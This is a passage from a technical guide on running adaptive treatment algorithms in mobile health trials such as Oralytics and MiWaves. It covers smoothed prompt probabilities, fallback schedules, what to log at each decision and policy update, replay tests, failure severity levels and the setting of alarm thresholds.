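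| ρ(x) | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

When a prompt has no benefit, the algorithm sends it with probability 0.3. This probability reaches 0.5 only when the benefit is about 0.08.

The smooth function matters most when the true benefit is close to zero. Suppose two teams run the same large trial and by chance get slightly different estimates. One team's bell curve is centred on 0.01 and the other's on −0.01, both with a standard deviation of 0.01. Under classical Thompson sampling, the probabilities are 0.84 and 0.16. Limiting these to between 0.2 and 0.8 still leaves the trials with opposite policies. With the smooth function, the probabilities are 0.32 and 0.28. Adding participants doesn't solve the problem under the classical method, because the bell curves narrow at the same rate as the estimates converge.

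Zhang, Closser and colleagues (2024) show in *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* how this instability can affect a trial's conclusions. For example, if prompts help early in the trial but do harm later, the estimated average effect may depend on when the policy sent most of its prompts. They show that, in simple settings, common estimates can be clearly positive in a fixed share of repeated trials and clearly negative in another fixed share, however many people each trial enrols. They also prove that many standard analyses settle on a consistent answer if the policies settle as the trial grows.

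The proof assumes that all participants start together, whereas Oralytics recruited about five people every two weeks. Zhang and colleagues expect the idea to extend to gradual recruitment but have not proved it. There is still good reason to use the smooth function, though the proof's guarantee does not cover a trial like Oralytics.

The designers also have to choose the slope of the curve. Ghosh and colleagues tested two slopes in simulated trials and chose the steeper one because it consistently brought higher rewards. But a steeper curve is closer to the hard cut at zero, so it loses some of the stability that the smooth function is meant to provide. The researchers suggest that future designs might also consider the power of the main analysis when setting the slope. A team could do this by repeating the simulated trial many times and measuring how much the final policies vary, along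 with the average reward.

### The Oralytics backup schedule

Limits only help while the algorithm is producing probabilities. For times when it can't, or when its decisions don't reach the phone, Oralytics relies on the schedule that the algorithm's service builds each morning for the rest of the 70 days. The service chooses the actions in three ways:

1. For today's two decision points, it uses the current policy and the participant's current state.
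2. For the next 13 days, it uses the current policy with a modified state. The time of day and the number of recent prompts are known in advance, because the schedule itself determines the prompts. The service carries forward the latest brushing average and assumes that the participant did not open the app the day before.
3. For all later days, it ignores the policy and the state and sends each prompt with probability 0.5.

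On a participant's first day, the schedule therefore has 2 decision points that use a current state, 26 that use a modified state and 112 that use a probability of 0.5. The phone stores the schedule and follows it until the participant opens the app and downloads a newer one.

The assumption about the app is reasonable for the people most likely to need the backup, because someone still using last week's schedule probably hasn't opened the app since. But it is wrong for the first day after they last opened the app, and during a server outage for participants who keep opening the app and find nothing new to download. In the earlier example with the starting values, this error would change the probability from 0.82 to 0.5 before smoothing.

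An old schedule also reflects an old policy, so the weekly update has no effect on a participant's prompts if they stay away from the app over a Sunday. This delays any improvement, but it can also protect the participant when an update makes the policy worse.

Oralytics has two other fallback procedures. If any step in building the schedule fails, the service creates a schedule in which every prompt has a 0.5 probability of being sent. If data arrive malformed or not at all, the service stores the affected data point but leaves it out when updating the policy.

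### Why MiWaves used a different design

MiWaves had no backup schedule. If the algorithm failed to return an action, the backend controller sent a prompt with probability 0.5. If an update failed, the algorithm kept using the last valid policy.

Trella and colleagues attribute the difference to the two systems' architecture. Oralytics depended on an outside company for its brushing data, and its app needed to work offline when new data or schedules didn't arrive. The MiWaves team controlled its whole data pipeline, so it could centralize the fallback.

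The timing of decisions also made a stored schedule less suitable for MiWaves. Its algorithm chose an action just after each check-in, using what the participant had reported about their cannabis use. A schedule made that morning would have had to rely on a prediction of the evening's answer.

A weakness of the central design is that the fallback runs only if the controller is working. In MiWaves, the controller and the algorithm share a machine, so a memory shortage could disable both. A team using this kind of fallback should run it on separate hardware from the algorithm or give the phone a simple rule of its own.

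### What happened when the systems failed

Oralytics used all three of its fallbacks. Trella and colleagues list two outages of the algorithm's service, one affecting 23 participants on November 16 and 17, 2023, and the other affecting 24 on January 24 and 25, 2024. During both, the phones kept using the schedules they already had. On the second day of an outage, even participants who opened the app every morning were following schedules made at least two days earlier.

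The outages add up to 94 participant-days, or at most 188 decision points out of about 11,000 in the trial. Some of those participants might not have opened the app anyway, so the outages probably changed fewer decisions than that.

The service also lost access to its own database on October 30, November 17 and February 21, which affected one, one and five participants respectively. These participants received schedules that gave every prompt a probability of 0.5. Each schedule stayed on the phone until the participant downloaded another, so it could remain in use after the fault ended.

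The team could have kept the previous day's schedule for these seven people. That schedule would still have used the learned policy for most of the next two weeks, whereas the replacement used no personal information. The replacement is, however, simple to analyse. A team with several fallbacks should decide which takes priority when more than one is available.

In late November and mid-December, the service failed to obtain app data, affecting one participant at a time. It saved the affected data points without learning from them. The failures lasted up to six days, so a fallback can keep a trial running while the underlying fault remains.

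In MiWaves, the controller chose actions with probability 0.5 on a few occasions when the algorithm crashed or did not respond. When the machine ran out of memory during an update, the last valid policy stayed in use for a day.

Trella and colleagues conclude that the fallbacks were worth the engineering effort, since the Oralytics team would otherwise have had to improvise changes to a registered treatment. The incidents support that conclusion, but they don't show whether participants brushed better with an old schedule than they would have with random prompts or no prompts, because nobody compared the options.

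### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | Safety | Personalization | Value for later analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last valid policy | As safe as that policy, including any hidden fault | High if the current state is available | Good, because the usual limits still apply |
| Stored schedule | Works without a connection but can't respond to a change in the participant | Falls as the schedule ages | Good if the team knows which schedule each phone used |
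| Fixed probability | Acceptable only if every possible action is safe | None | Most precise at 0.5, but says little about the learned policy |
| No action | Acceptable only if missing the treatment is harmless | None | No comparison between actions is possible |

The last valid policy is the natural fallback when only the update has failed. If the phone's connection is unreliable, a schedule stored on the phone is better, because the other options may depend on a server that the phone can't reach. A fixed probability suits a short failure in which the state or policy is missing, provided both actions are safe.

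Sending nothing when the algorithm fails withholds the treatment from everyone affected, even though it seems cautious. It can also distort the trial's results if failures are more common at certain times or among certain people.

A fallback probability of 0.5 can burden participants even in a trial of harmless prompts. Suppose the policy has learned to prompt someone with probability 0.2 because they already receive too many messages. In a two-day failure, the fallback raises the expected number of prompts from 0.8 to 2, which hardly matters. Over two weeks the increase is from about 6 to 14, which could undo what the algorithm had learned about avoiding burden. In Oralytics, the people most exposed to this had not opened the app for more than two weeks, and they may have been the least willing to receive more prompts.

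The fixed probability can differ from 0.5. LowSalt4Life 2 sent notifications with a fixed probability of 0.8 for the first two months, so a similar trial could return to its own starting probability. Participants would then get a treatment they had already received, but the trial would lose some statistical precision.

Choosing at random is acceptable only when either action would be safe for that participant at that moment. With drug doses, for example, the team has to use the participant's state to rule out unsafe doses before applying the limits and the random choice to the rest. But a fallback often starts because the state is missing, and then the system can't tell which actions are safe. It needs a default that is safe whatever the participant's state, or a clinician who can decide in time.

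### Failures with no obvious fallback

After some failures, nothing can replace the missing step. Trella and colleagues give the example of data that are needed for the later analysis but never reach the database. Although the system can still choose another action, it can't recreate a measurement it failed to save.

Other failures can be detected only after they have done harm. The Oralytics team couldn't tell that someone had received too many prompts in a week until most of that week had passed. A hard cap on the phone could prevent this by blocking prompts after a set number. But once the cap applies, the probability of a prompt is zero, so those decision points can no longer help to measure the effect of prompting.

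A fallback also can't start if the system doesn't recognise the failure. Early in Oralytics, the controller stopped waiting before it had received every participant's schedule and sent some phones blank ones. The algorithm was working correctly and the phones had received a schedule, so no fallback replaced the missing prompts. The app could have prevented this fault by keeping its old schedule unless the new one contained an explicit action, including "send nothing", for every remaining decision point.

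## What to record at every decision and update

When a phone follows an old schedule, or a fallback chooses at random, the action doesn't come from the current policy. Unless the system records the action's source at the time, nobody can work it out months later. Ordinary decisions need the same record, because the policy changes every week or even every day.

Ghosh and colleagues call the standard for such a record *deployment reproducibility*. The same inputs and policy must always lead to the same decision, and someone else must be able to confirm from the logs that they did. They recommend logging all inputs, outputs, policies and update steps, along with every source of randomness.

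### The recording plan

Trella and colleagues published the database schemas of Oralytics and MiWaves, which list the tables and columns in each algorithm's database. The plan below combines the two.

| What to record | How the trials stored it | What becomes unrecoverable without it |
|---|---|---|
| State used for the decision | The exact values given to the policy, including any estimates | The reason for the probability |
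| State as later observed | In Oralytics, a separate column for the actual brushing average | The error in the estimates, and the correct input for the next update |
| Action-selection probability | One number per decision | The weight of each decision in the later analysis |
| Action | 1 for a prompt, 0 for none | The treatment chosen for the participant |
| Random seed | A whole number, from 0 to 999 in Oralytics | Proof that chance, and not a fault, produced the action |
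| Policy number | In Oralytics, 0 for the starting policy, 1 for the first update and so on | The link between a decision and the policy behind it |
| Schedule number | In Oralytics, one for each schedule, plus the latest one on the phone | Which of several planned actions the phone carried out |
| Reward and its raw components | In Oralytics, brushing time, pressure time, capped and uncapped quality, and each part of the penalty | The health outcome, if the reward mixes it with something else |
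| Timestamps | In MiWaves, when the system chose the action, when it sent the message and when the participant tapped it | The order of events |
| Code version | In MiWaves, an identifier for the exact code, stored with each policy | The rule that turned the inputs into a decision |
| Data used in each update | In Oralytics, a mark on each row; in MiWaves, a saved file | The cause of a wrong policy |

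If the rest of the record survives, the trial team can recreate a missing action from the probability and the seed, or a missing probability from the state, policy and code. It cannot recover a lost seed or raw measurement.

Storage space is a poor reason to leave anything out of the record. Oralytics kept every row of every schedule, including rows that a newer schedule replaced. A participant who got a new schedule each morning would generate 140 + 138 + … + 2 = 4,970 rows, and the phone would carry out 140 of them. Any ordinary database can hold the resulting 390,000 or so rows for 79 participants. The d3center, a University of Michigan research centre, offers the Oralytics algorithm's backend code for other teams to build on.

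### A lost probability

Suppose a trial has 1,000 decision points and prompts have no effect on brushing. At half of the decision points, the participant brushes for 120 seconds and the policy sends a prompt with probability 0.8. At the other half, the participant brushes for 60 seconds and the policy sends a prompt with probability 0.2.

| | Prompt | No prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Decision points with good brushing (120 seconds) | 400 | 100 |
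| Decision points with poor brushing (60 seconds) | 100 | 400 |
| Plain average | 108 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Good brushing after weighting | 400/0.8 = 500 | 100/0.2 = 500 |
| Poor brushing after weighting | 100/0.2 = 500 | 400/0.8 = 500 |
| Weighted average | 90 seconds | 90 seconds |

In the plain averages, people brushed 36 seconds longer with a prompt than without one because the policy sent most of its prompts to people who were brushing well anyway.

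*Inverse-probability weighting* removes this false effect. It weights each decision point by 1 divided by the probability of the action that occurred, which is 1/p after a prompt and 1/(1 − p) after no prompt. A prompt that had a probability of 0.2 therefore counts five times, because it represents itself and four similar decision points at which the participant got no prompt.

The limits on the probabilities also limit these weights. If the probabilities stay between 0.2 and 0.8, no decision point counts more than five times. At the LowSalt4Life 2 cap of 0.95, a decision to send nothing could count 20 times, so one unusual result would move the estimate much further.

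If the probabilities in this example were missing, an analyst could recover them by counting, since prompts went out at 400 of the 500 decision points with good brushing. Counting wouldn't work in Oralytics, where the policy changed weekly and two of the state variables could take almost any value, so few decision points shared a probability. The analyst would have to recalculate each one from the stored state and policy. Trella and colleagues warn that this can become difficult if a bug or an operating-system update forces a change to the code during the trial. Saving each probability is much safer, and the Oralytics update also requires it for action centring.

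A wrong probability can be more harmful than a missing one because the analysis still runs. Suppose a fallback handles 50 of the 500 decision points with good brushing and sends prompts with probability 0.5, but the log records the policy's 0.8. Only 5 percent of the records are wrong, yet the weighted comparison now shows prompts reducing brushing by about 2.7 seconds. The system should therefore record the probability used to choose each action and whether it came from the policy or a fallback.

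Even with correct weights, an ordinary confidence interval may contain the true effect less often than it should, because the treatment probabilities depend on earlier results. Song, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs*, reviewed 36 studies of trials whose treatment probabilities change as results come in. Where each measure was relevant, 26 of 32 studies evaluated statistical power, but only 8 of 35 evaluated bias in the estimates and 5 of 12 checked how often the intervals contained the true value. Because the methods have been tested so unevenly and a better one may appear later, a team should keep the full records, not just the weights for one planned analysis.

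### Two versions of the state

The state used for a decision can differ from the state observed later, so the team needs to record both. Suppose an Oralytics participant has averaged 90 seconds of brushing when their phone downloads a schedule. They then don't open the app for ten days, while their average rises to 115 seconds. The probability of each prompt in that schedule was still based on the 90-second average.

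The reward depends on the new average, which is above the 111-second threshold for penalizing frequent prompts. If this person was prompted at 60 percent of recent decision points, the provisional penalty of 100 applies, so a prompt followed by 120 seconds of good brushing earns a reward of 20. An analyst with only the old average would calculate a reward of 120, while one with only the new average would get the reward right but the probability wrong.

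Each row of the Oralytics update table contains the actual state alongside the probability calculated from the estimated state. Anyone who recalculated the probability from that row alone would get a different number and might wrongly suspect a fault.

In one deployment of HeartSteps, a physical activity app, the algorithm made decisions using unlogged estimates of step counts. Real counts later replaced the estimates, so nobody could reconstruct those decisions. Ghosh and colleagues therefore advise teams to store estimates separately and never overwrite them when the real data arrive.

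Trials that sometimes rule out an action also need to record which actions were available at each decision. HeartSteps, for example, sent no suggestions when the phone's sensors indicated that someone might be driving. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) later re-ran the HeartSteps algorithm 500 times for each user to check whether apparent personalization could have arisen by chance. The re-runs required the starting values, the states, the update rule, the probability formula and a record of when each user was available. Without that last record, an analyst can't tell whether a suggestion was ruled out or the algorithm chose not to send one.

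### Rewards, times and raw measurements

Different measurements can produce the same reward. In Oralytics, a reward of 80 could mean 80 seconds of good brushing with no penalty, or 180 seconds with a penalty of 100. The trial's main analysis concerns brushing quality, not the reward, so the team saved every measurement used to calculate the reward. When planning the next trial, designers can also use these measurements to work out what the reward would have been under a different penalty.

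Missing data need their own code. The Oralytics toothbrush had no storage, so some sessions were lost when it couldn't connect. If the database fills such a gap with a zero, the algorithm will treat a connection fault as a missed brushing session.

Ghosh and colleagues recommend taking timestamps from the device, because a server's timestamps include the transmission delay. For example, someone might brush their teeth at 7:50 and get a prompt at 8:00, but the brushing data might not reach the server until 8:20. The server would then record the brushing as happening after the prompt, and the prompt would appear to have worked.

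The recorded action supports conclusions about sending a prompt but not about reading one, because even a perfect log can't show whether anyone read it. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the protocol for the HeartSteps II trial, explains that phones record a notification only when someone taps it. If a participant just reads the message on the lock screen, the phone doesn't record it.

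Some sensors produce too much data to send immediately. At two bytes per reading, a sensor that takes 100 readings a second produces about 17 megabytes a day, and one that takes 100,000 produces about 17 gigabytes. Ghosh and colleagues recommend compressing the data without loss, storing them on the device and deleting them only after a successful upload. If that is impossible, the team should save the summary values that the algorithm used, together with the code that calculated them. For a pulse sensor, this includes the filter settings and the rules for discarding poor signals, since a change in either can look like a change in the participant's heart rate.

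### What to save at each update

The record of each update needs a full copy of the new policy. For Oralytics, the copy consisted of the centre and spread of the estimate for every coefficient, and how the estimates varied together. MiWaves also saved its estimates of the noise in the data and the differences between participants, because it recalculated both each week. Trella and colleagues used the saved Oralytics policies to trace how the estimated benefit of prompts changed between updates, which would have been much harder if each policy had overwritten the last.

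The two trials recorded the data behind an update differently. Oralytics marked each row with the number of the first policy that used it. Since every update used all earlier rows, the fifth update used the rows marked 1 to 5. MiWaves saved a data file for each update and a list of the participants it covered. The Oralytics method takes less space, but if somebody later corrects a row, only a saved file still contains the value that the algorithm learned from.

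The code version has to cover more than the learning algorithm. Ghosh and colleagues include the programs that prepare sensor data and compress files. The team should also save the versions of software libraries, because the same seed can produce a different action if the random number generator changes.

### The replay test

A *replay test* checks whether the records are complete enough to reproduce what the algorithm did. It should run on a separate machine that has only the stored records and code, so that it can't borrow missing information from the live system. For one decision, it has three steps:

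1. Load the recorded code version and policy.
2. Feed in the state used for the decision, recalculate the probability and compare it with the stored one.
3. Start the random number generator from the stored seed, draw a number and check that it leads to the same action.

Suppose the stored probability is 0.62 and the seed produces the number 0.35. Since 0.35 is below 0.62, the replay sends a prompt, and the log must show one too. If a fallback made the decision, the test should replay the fallback rule instead.

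Checking only the action can miss errors in the replay. If the true probability was 0.5 and the replay wrongly calculates 0.6, the actions differ only when the random number falls between the two, or 10 percent of the time. With this error, there is a 12 percent chance that 20 replayed actions would all match. Comparing the probabilities would reveal the error at the first decision.

The team should also replay each update separately, by rerunning the recorded code on the saved data and comparing the resulting policy with the stored one. The Oralytics and MiWaves teams did this after each update. Different machines may round numbers slightly differently, so the team should decide in advance how large a difference to ignore.

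Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking that updates are reproducible before and after launch. Replaying each day's decisions overnight also makes sense, since even with all 79 Oralytics participants active at once there would be only 158 a day. After any change to the code or server, the team should replay some old decisions on the new version and make sure it can explain every difference. The team should also do a final replay before anyone shuts down the servers. If it waits until then for its first replay, it may discover that a field has been empty since the first day.

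A decision can pass the replay test and still be wrong. When the MiWaves code got the time of day wrong, a replay with the same code and the same wrong time would have produced the same action. A replay also can't reveal a change in how a toothbrush or fitness tracker processes its readings. Manufacturers can make such changes without notice, so the team should record the device's software version whenever it is available.

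### Agreements between the teams

No single team can record all of this. In Oralytics, for example, after the algorithm decided to send a prompt, the backend controller chose its content at random. The algorithm's database has no column for that content, so unless the controller's developers save it, nobody can find out later whether the chance to win a gift worked better than a message about brushing.

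Trella and colleagues recommend that the teams agree before the trial on who will document which data and which problems. A sensible starting point is to give each record to the team whose software handles the information first:

| Team | What it records |
|---|---|
| App | Schedules downloaded, prompts displayed and tapped, app openings, the phone's time and time zone, app version |
| Backend controller | Participants joining and leaving, sensor data and their arrival times, prompt content, failed requests to the algorithm, any fallback action that the controller chooses |
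| Algorithm | Both versions of the state, probability, seed, policy, reward, update data, code version |

The records also need a shared identifier so that the teams can match them. MiWaves gave each request for an action its own number. At the end of the decision period, the controller returned this number with the action, probability, seed and policy number. The algorithm's service then used the number to look up its own record of the same decision.

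The agreement should also state who must hear about a change. On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants but the algorithm's list stayed the same, and some people received actions meant for others.

For each failure, one named person should write down when it happened, which participants and decision points it affected, which fallback ran and how the team fixed it. The analyst needs this information even if no participant noticed anything, because an unrecorded failure can still reduce the trial's power. An outside supplier, such as the toothbrush company in Oralytics, may not agree to keep these records. In that case, the backend team should save the supplier's data exactly as they arrive, before the team's own software converts them.

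## Ranking failures by severity and setting alarms

A complete record lets an analyst work out later what went wrong in a trial. To protect current participants, the team also needs to learn of failures as they happen and know how urgently to fix each one. Trella and colleagues advise teams to list foreseeable failures before launch, rank them by severity and program the system to send an alarm when one occurs.

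### Red, yellow and green

| Severity level | What the failure damages | Example | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Participants' experience, or the scientific value of the data | The algorithm assigns someone an unreasonable number of prompts over a week | Document it, fix it and confirm the fix immediately |
| Yellow | The algorithm's ability to learn, or to choose actions with its latest policy | The algorithm can't get a participant's current state from the backend controller | Document and resolve it, after any red failures |
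| Green | The later analysis, if nobody documents what happened | Someone repairs a crashed algorithm but doesn't record the repair or the fallback | Complete the record and pass it to the data analyst |

Most green failures in the two trials were red or yellow failures with unfinished paperwork. For example, a red failure that the team has fixed but not yet written up stays open as green.

Red and yellow failures both trigger an alarm immediately and differ only in how soon someone has to act. The guidelines give no deadlines in hours, so each team has to set its own, such as "before the next decision point" for red failures.

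Ranking real incidents is harder than it looks from the table. When the Oralytics controller sent some phones blank schedules, Trella and colleagues ranked the incident green. Participants missed their prompts, but the algorithm itself had worked correctly. They ranked the MiWaves mix-up, in which some people received actions meant for others, as yellow. Yet the mix-up began with a failure to notice that someone had left the trial, which their own guidelines list as a possible cause of red failures.

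In both cases the rank seems to reflect which software was at fault more than what happened to participants. A team deciding what to fix first would do better to rank failures by effect and record the cause separately. The ranking method also affects how a trial looks afterwards. The Oralytics tally shows no red failures, even though an engineering fault spoiled the saved data of seven participants.

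### When a fallback lowers the rank

A failure is red if the algorithm returns no action and nothing replaces it, because the participant gets no treatment and the analyst loses a decision point. If a fallback procedure chooses the action with a known probability, the failure is yellow. The participant loses personalization but may still get a prompt, and the analyst can still use the data. In MiWaves, the algorithm failed to compute actions on two occasions, affecting 37 participants in total. Both failures were yellow because the controller chose actions at random instead.

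The lower rank is justified only if the fallback ran, so the alarm should report whether it did. The lower rank should also expire, because a fallback that hardly matters for two days can burden participants over two weeks. Neither trial's published list includes a time limit after which a yellow failure becomes red again, but a team could easily add one.

Failures that no fallback can help with, such as data that the system never saved, stay red.

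### Two alarm systems

| | Oralytics | MiWaves |
|---|---|---|
| Red alarms on the published list | 3 | 5 |
| Yellow alarms on the published list | 7 | 66 |
| Who checked the number of prompts | Staff, by hand | Software |
| Developers | One experienced, one junior | One experienced |
| Time needed | Under two months for the monitoring | Three weeks of planning and three months of building for the whole algorithm system, including the monitoring |

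In Oralytics, a red alarm meant that a participant had received prompts at every decision point in the past seven days, that a participant had received none in that time, or that there was an error in saving data. Trella and colleagues originally described the prompt-count check as part of the code, but the 2026 paper reports that staff did it by hand because the developers had no time to automate it. The later account is probably right because it is more specific and gives a reason.

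MiWaves set its red alarms for these situations:

- more than 80 percent of active participants received a message at the same decision point;
- more than 80 percent received none;
- one participant received messages at more than 80 percent of decision points in the past seven days;
- one participant received none at more than 80 percent of them;
- the algorithm returned an action-selection probability below 0.2 or above 0.8.

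The yellow alarms differed more. Oralytics used broad checks that detected failures but often didn't identify the cause. One check, for any response from the app's data service that the algorithm couldn't read, fired eight times. In some cases the algorithm had made too many requests and received an empty reply, and in others the participant's raw data were malformed. The alarm was the same for both, so the developers had to find the cause themselves.

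MiWaves gave each kind of error its own number, grouped by task, so that a developer could tell from the code where to start looking. Codes in the 100s were for registering participants, the 200s for choosing an action, the 300s for the data collected at the end of a decision period, and the 400s for the update. For example, code 317 means the controller returned no data for a finished decision period, and 318 means it returned data for more than one.

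Trella and colleagues conclude that the specific alarms took more work to build but made diagnosis faster. That is plausible, but they report no diagnosis times for either trial. The MiWaves team also had an easier job, since it could learn from Oralytics and controlled its own data pipeline. The build times can't be compared, because the MiWaves figure covers the whole algorithm system while the Oralytics figure covers only the monitoring.

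A team with only two months could still make broad alarms more useful by having each one include the raw response, the time of the last successful request and the number of requests in the past minute. In Oralytics, the request count would have immediately suggested that the request limit was the problem.

### Emails, dashboards and daily summaries

In both trials, staff received an automatic email when the software detected a failure. The email described the error and mentioned any fallback that had run. Staff then alerted the algorithm's developers, who diagnosed and fixed the problem and documented what had happened.

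Oralytics also had a browser dashboard that combined data from the algorithm and the app. It showed how many prompts each participant was due to receive, which prompts the system had scheduled successfully, and how participants were using the app. Staff checked it daily and contacted the engineers if a participant's number of prompts looked too high or too low.

MiWaves staff relied on daily checks of their inbox. Besides the alarms, they received a daily summary under a different subject line. It listed participants without their names and gave the number and proportion of each participant's last 14 decision points at which the algorithm had sent a message.

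A daily summary is also useful alongside alarms because staff will know to check the system if the summary doesn't arrive. If a system sends emails only when something fails, an empty inbox may mean that all is well or that the email program has crashed.

An alarm sent immediately can still go unread for almost a day if people check their email once a day, and either trial could pass two decision points in that time. The wait can be longer at weekends. Oralytics ran its weekly update on Sunday mornings, so a team that worked only on weekdays would not see a failed update until Monday. For red failures, a team needs something more intrusive than email, such as an automated phone call, and a named person to answer it.

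### How often chance sets off an alarm

The algorithm chooses actions at random, so some participants will get an unusual number of prompts even when everything works. Suppose the probability of a prompt is p at each of n decision points and the draws are independent. The chance of at least k prompts is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j decision points out of n. There are 14 decision points in a week, and 80 percent of 14 is 11.2, so the MiWaves alarm for too many messages requires at least 12. The Oralytics alarm requires all 14.

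| Probability of a prompt | MiWaves alarm (12 or more) | Oralytics alarm (all 14) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65% of weeks | 0.006% |
| 0.6 | 4.0% | 0.08% |
| 0.7 | 16% | 0.7% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 4.4% |

The alarms for too few prompts mirror these figures, so 16 percent applies at a probability of 0.3 and 45 percent at 0.2.

The MiWaves threshold is awkward because it equals the highest probability the policy may use. If the algorithm correctly learns that messages help someone a lot, it will send them with a probability close to 0.8, and the alarm will go off in nearly half of that person's weeks. If it learns with fair certainty that messages don't help someone, it will send them with a probability of about 0.3, which would trigger the alarm for too few messages in about one week in six.

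How often an alarm for the whole group goes off by chance depends on how many people are active. With five participants, "more than 80 percent received nothing" means all five. If each has a 0.5 probability of receiving something, this happens by chance at 3 percent of decision points, or about once every 16 days. With ten participants, at least nine must receive nothing, which happens at 1 percent of decision points. With twenty, the alarm goes off at 0.1 percent. But if the policy settles near a probability of 0.2 for everybody, the alarm goes off about half the time in a large group, and enrolling more people doesn't reduce that.

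MiWaves had one red alarm that chance can't trigger, because a probability outside the policy's limits of 0.2 and 0.8 must come from a fault. Some failed calculations return a special value, "not a number", which most programming languages treat as neither less than 0.2 nor greater than 0.8, so a check for those two conditions would miss it. It is safer for the software to raise an alarm unless the probability is between the limits.

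### The missing MiWaves alarms

Trella and colleagues report that they never detected an unreasonable number of prompts in either trial. This is unsurprising for Oralytics, whose 79 participants each spent ten weeks in the trial. Over those 790 participant-weeks, with a 0.5 probability of sending each prompt, the two alarms together would go off by chance about 0.1 times on average.

The absence of alarms in MiWaves is much harder to explain. Its 122 participants each spent about four full weeks in the trial, for a total of about 488 participant-weeks. At a constant message probability of 0.5, the alarms for too many and too few messages together go off in 1.3 percent of weeks, so about six would be expected by chance. Any other constant probability gives more. Even at the 1.3 percent rate, the chance of seeing none is less than 1 in 500.

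The published rule is stricter than a weekly check because it applies "at any time" to the last seven days. Checking each participant daily from day 7 onwards would find about 38 participant-days past one threshold or the other, though many of the seven-day windows overlap. Taken literally, the rule would flag every participant after their first decision point, when they have received messages at either 100 percent or 0 percent of their decision points. Either the team applied the rule differently from its wording, or the alarm did not work as intended.

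None of the published accounts explains which. Ghosh and colleagues explain how the algorithm sets its probabilities but not how the software applied the alarms. d3center's *About this code*, which introduces the public release of the MiWaves backend code, describes the code's general structure but not the alarm rules.

Participants' impressions don't resolve the question either. *It felt more real* (Ghosh, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey that 112 participants completed at the end of the trial. On a scale from 1 (too few messages) to 3 (too many), the average answer was 1.95. That is reassuring about the trial as a whole, but a few people could still have had 12 messages in a week.

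One possible explanation is that the probabilities varied within each week. If the policy had used 0.8 every evening and 0.2 every morning, the weekly totals would have stayed closer to seven, and the expected number of chance alarms would have fallen from six to about one. But the probabilities would have had to be this extreme for nearly everybody from the start. Staff may also have recognised some alarms as chance and not counted them, or the check may never have run.

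The team could find out by counting the actions, which are all in the trial database. The daily summaries also gave the proportions that the rule uses. Until someone does this, the absence of these alarms in MiWaves is weak evidence that nobody received too many or too few messages.

### Choosing a threshold

A stricter threshold causes fewer chance alarms but misses more real faults. The table below uses the 488 participant-weeks of MiWaves. Its last column gives the chance that one participant's first full week triggers an alarm when a fault has raised the probability of a prompt to 0.95.

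| Threshold | Chance alarms if p = 0.5 | If p = 0.7 | If p = 0.8 | Fault caught in a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or more | 3 | 78 | 219 | 97% |
| 13 or more | 0.4 | 23 | 97 | 85% |
| All 14 | 0.03 | 3 | 21 | 49% |

If most probabilities stay near 0.5, a threshold of 13 works well because it produces less than one chance alarm in the whole trial and is likely to catch the fault. If the policy often uses 0.8, no threshold works well, since even the strictest produces 21 chance alarms and misses half of the faults.

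The difficulty arises because a team may use one number to check both whether a participant is overburdened and whether the software is broken. An alarm about burden is never really false, because someone who gets 13 prompts in a week by chance has still received all 13. The team should respond by deciding what to do for that person, and there may be no bug to find. Clinical staff should set the threshold for burden alarms according to how many prompts people can tolerate.

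To detect broken software, the team should compare the number of prompts with the number that the recorded probabilities predict:

z = (prompts sent − Σp) / √(Σp(1 − p))

The sums run over all decision points in the period, for all participants. At its rate of enrolment, Oralytics had around 25 people active at once, with 50 decision points a day. If every probability is 0.5, the expected number of prompts a day is 25, with a standard deviation of 3.5. An alarm set at three standard deviations goes off when the day's total is 14 or fewer, or 36 or more. This happens by chance on about 0.26 percent of days, or less than once on average in a ten-month trial. If a fault silently stopped prompts at half of the decision points, the alarm would have a 79 percent chance of going off on the first day.

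This comparison doesn't set off an alarm when a probability of 0.8 is justified, because the expected number of prompts rises too. For the same reason, it can't detect a bad update. If a faulty policy gives everybody a probability of 0.8, then 40 prompts a day is exactly the expected number. The comparison is also weak at the start of a trial, when few people are enrolled, so the team should then add up the counts from several days.

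All these figures assume independent draws. In Oralytics, a long run of prompts tends to lower the probability of the next one, so the calculation may overstate the number of chance alarms. The team can get a better estimate by switching on the alarms in the digital twin and running the whole trial several hundred times without faults. They can then add faults one at a time and measure how long each alarm takes to go off. The final threshold depends on staff time. If two people together can investigate one alarm a week and the design produces three a day, they will learn to ignore the alarms.

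### Failures that nobody listed

An alarm list can miss failures because people write it before they know what will go wrong. Staff, not an alarm, noticed the blank Oralytics schedules, and the MiWaves team added a low-memory alarm only after memory shortages had crashed its system.

In the 2024 version of their monitoring paper, Trella and colleagues list nine alarms for Oralytics. The 2026 version adds a tenth, for an outage of the algorithm's entire service, the failure that affected the most participants. They don't say in either version whether the team had this alarm during the trial. A service that is down can't send an email about the outage, so a separate machine has to check for a regular signal from the service and raise the alarm when the signal stops.

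Longer lists help up to a point. Six of the 66 yellow codes in MiWaves are for an "unknown error" at a particular step, such as the update or the choice of an action. These can catch problems nobody predicted, but only if the program detects an error, not if it runs normally and produces the wrong result. For example, MiWaves had no alarm for a wrong but valid time of day, and the Oralytics alarm for errors in saving data would not go off if the database saved a wrong value successfully.

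Participants also experienced some problems that were on neither list. In the MiWaves survey, they rated the frequency of technical problems, such as app crashes, at 2.46 on average, between "rarely" and "sometimes". Ghosh and colleagues also report that debugging notifications reached participants. The alarm list covered the algorithm and its exchanges with the controller, so an app crash on a participant's phone would not have triggered an alarm.

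Some experimental evidence on how to do better comes from a distant field. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had AI agents write programs for arcade games, a simulated online service and other computer tasks. Many programs included checks on the conditions they relied on. The researchers then changed the environment, for instance by altering what an action did, and examined cases where a program lost more than half of its usual performance. In four of the five kinds of task, the checks failed to flag at least half of these failures.

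In a submarine game, a program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number of divers on board. After the game was changed so that divers swam away, the submarine never reached one. The check had nothing to test, so no alarm went off when the program stopped rescuing divers. A health trial could fail in much the same way, because an alarm for unreadable data can't go off if the controller has stopped requesting data.

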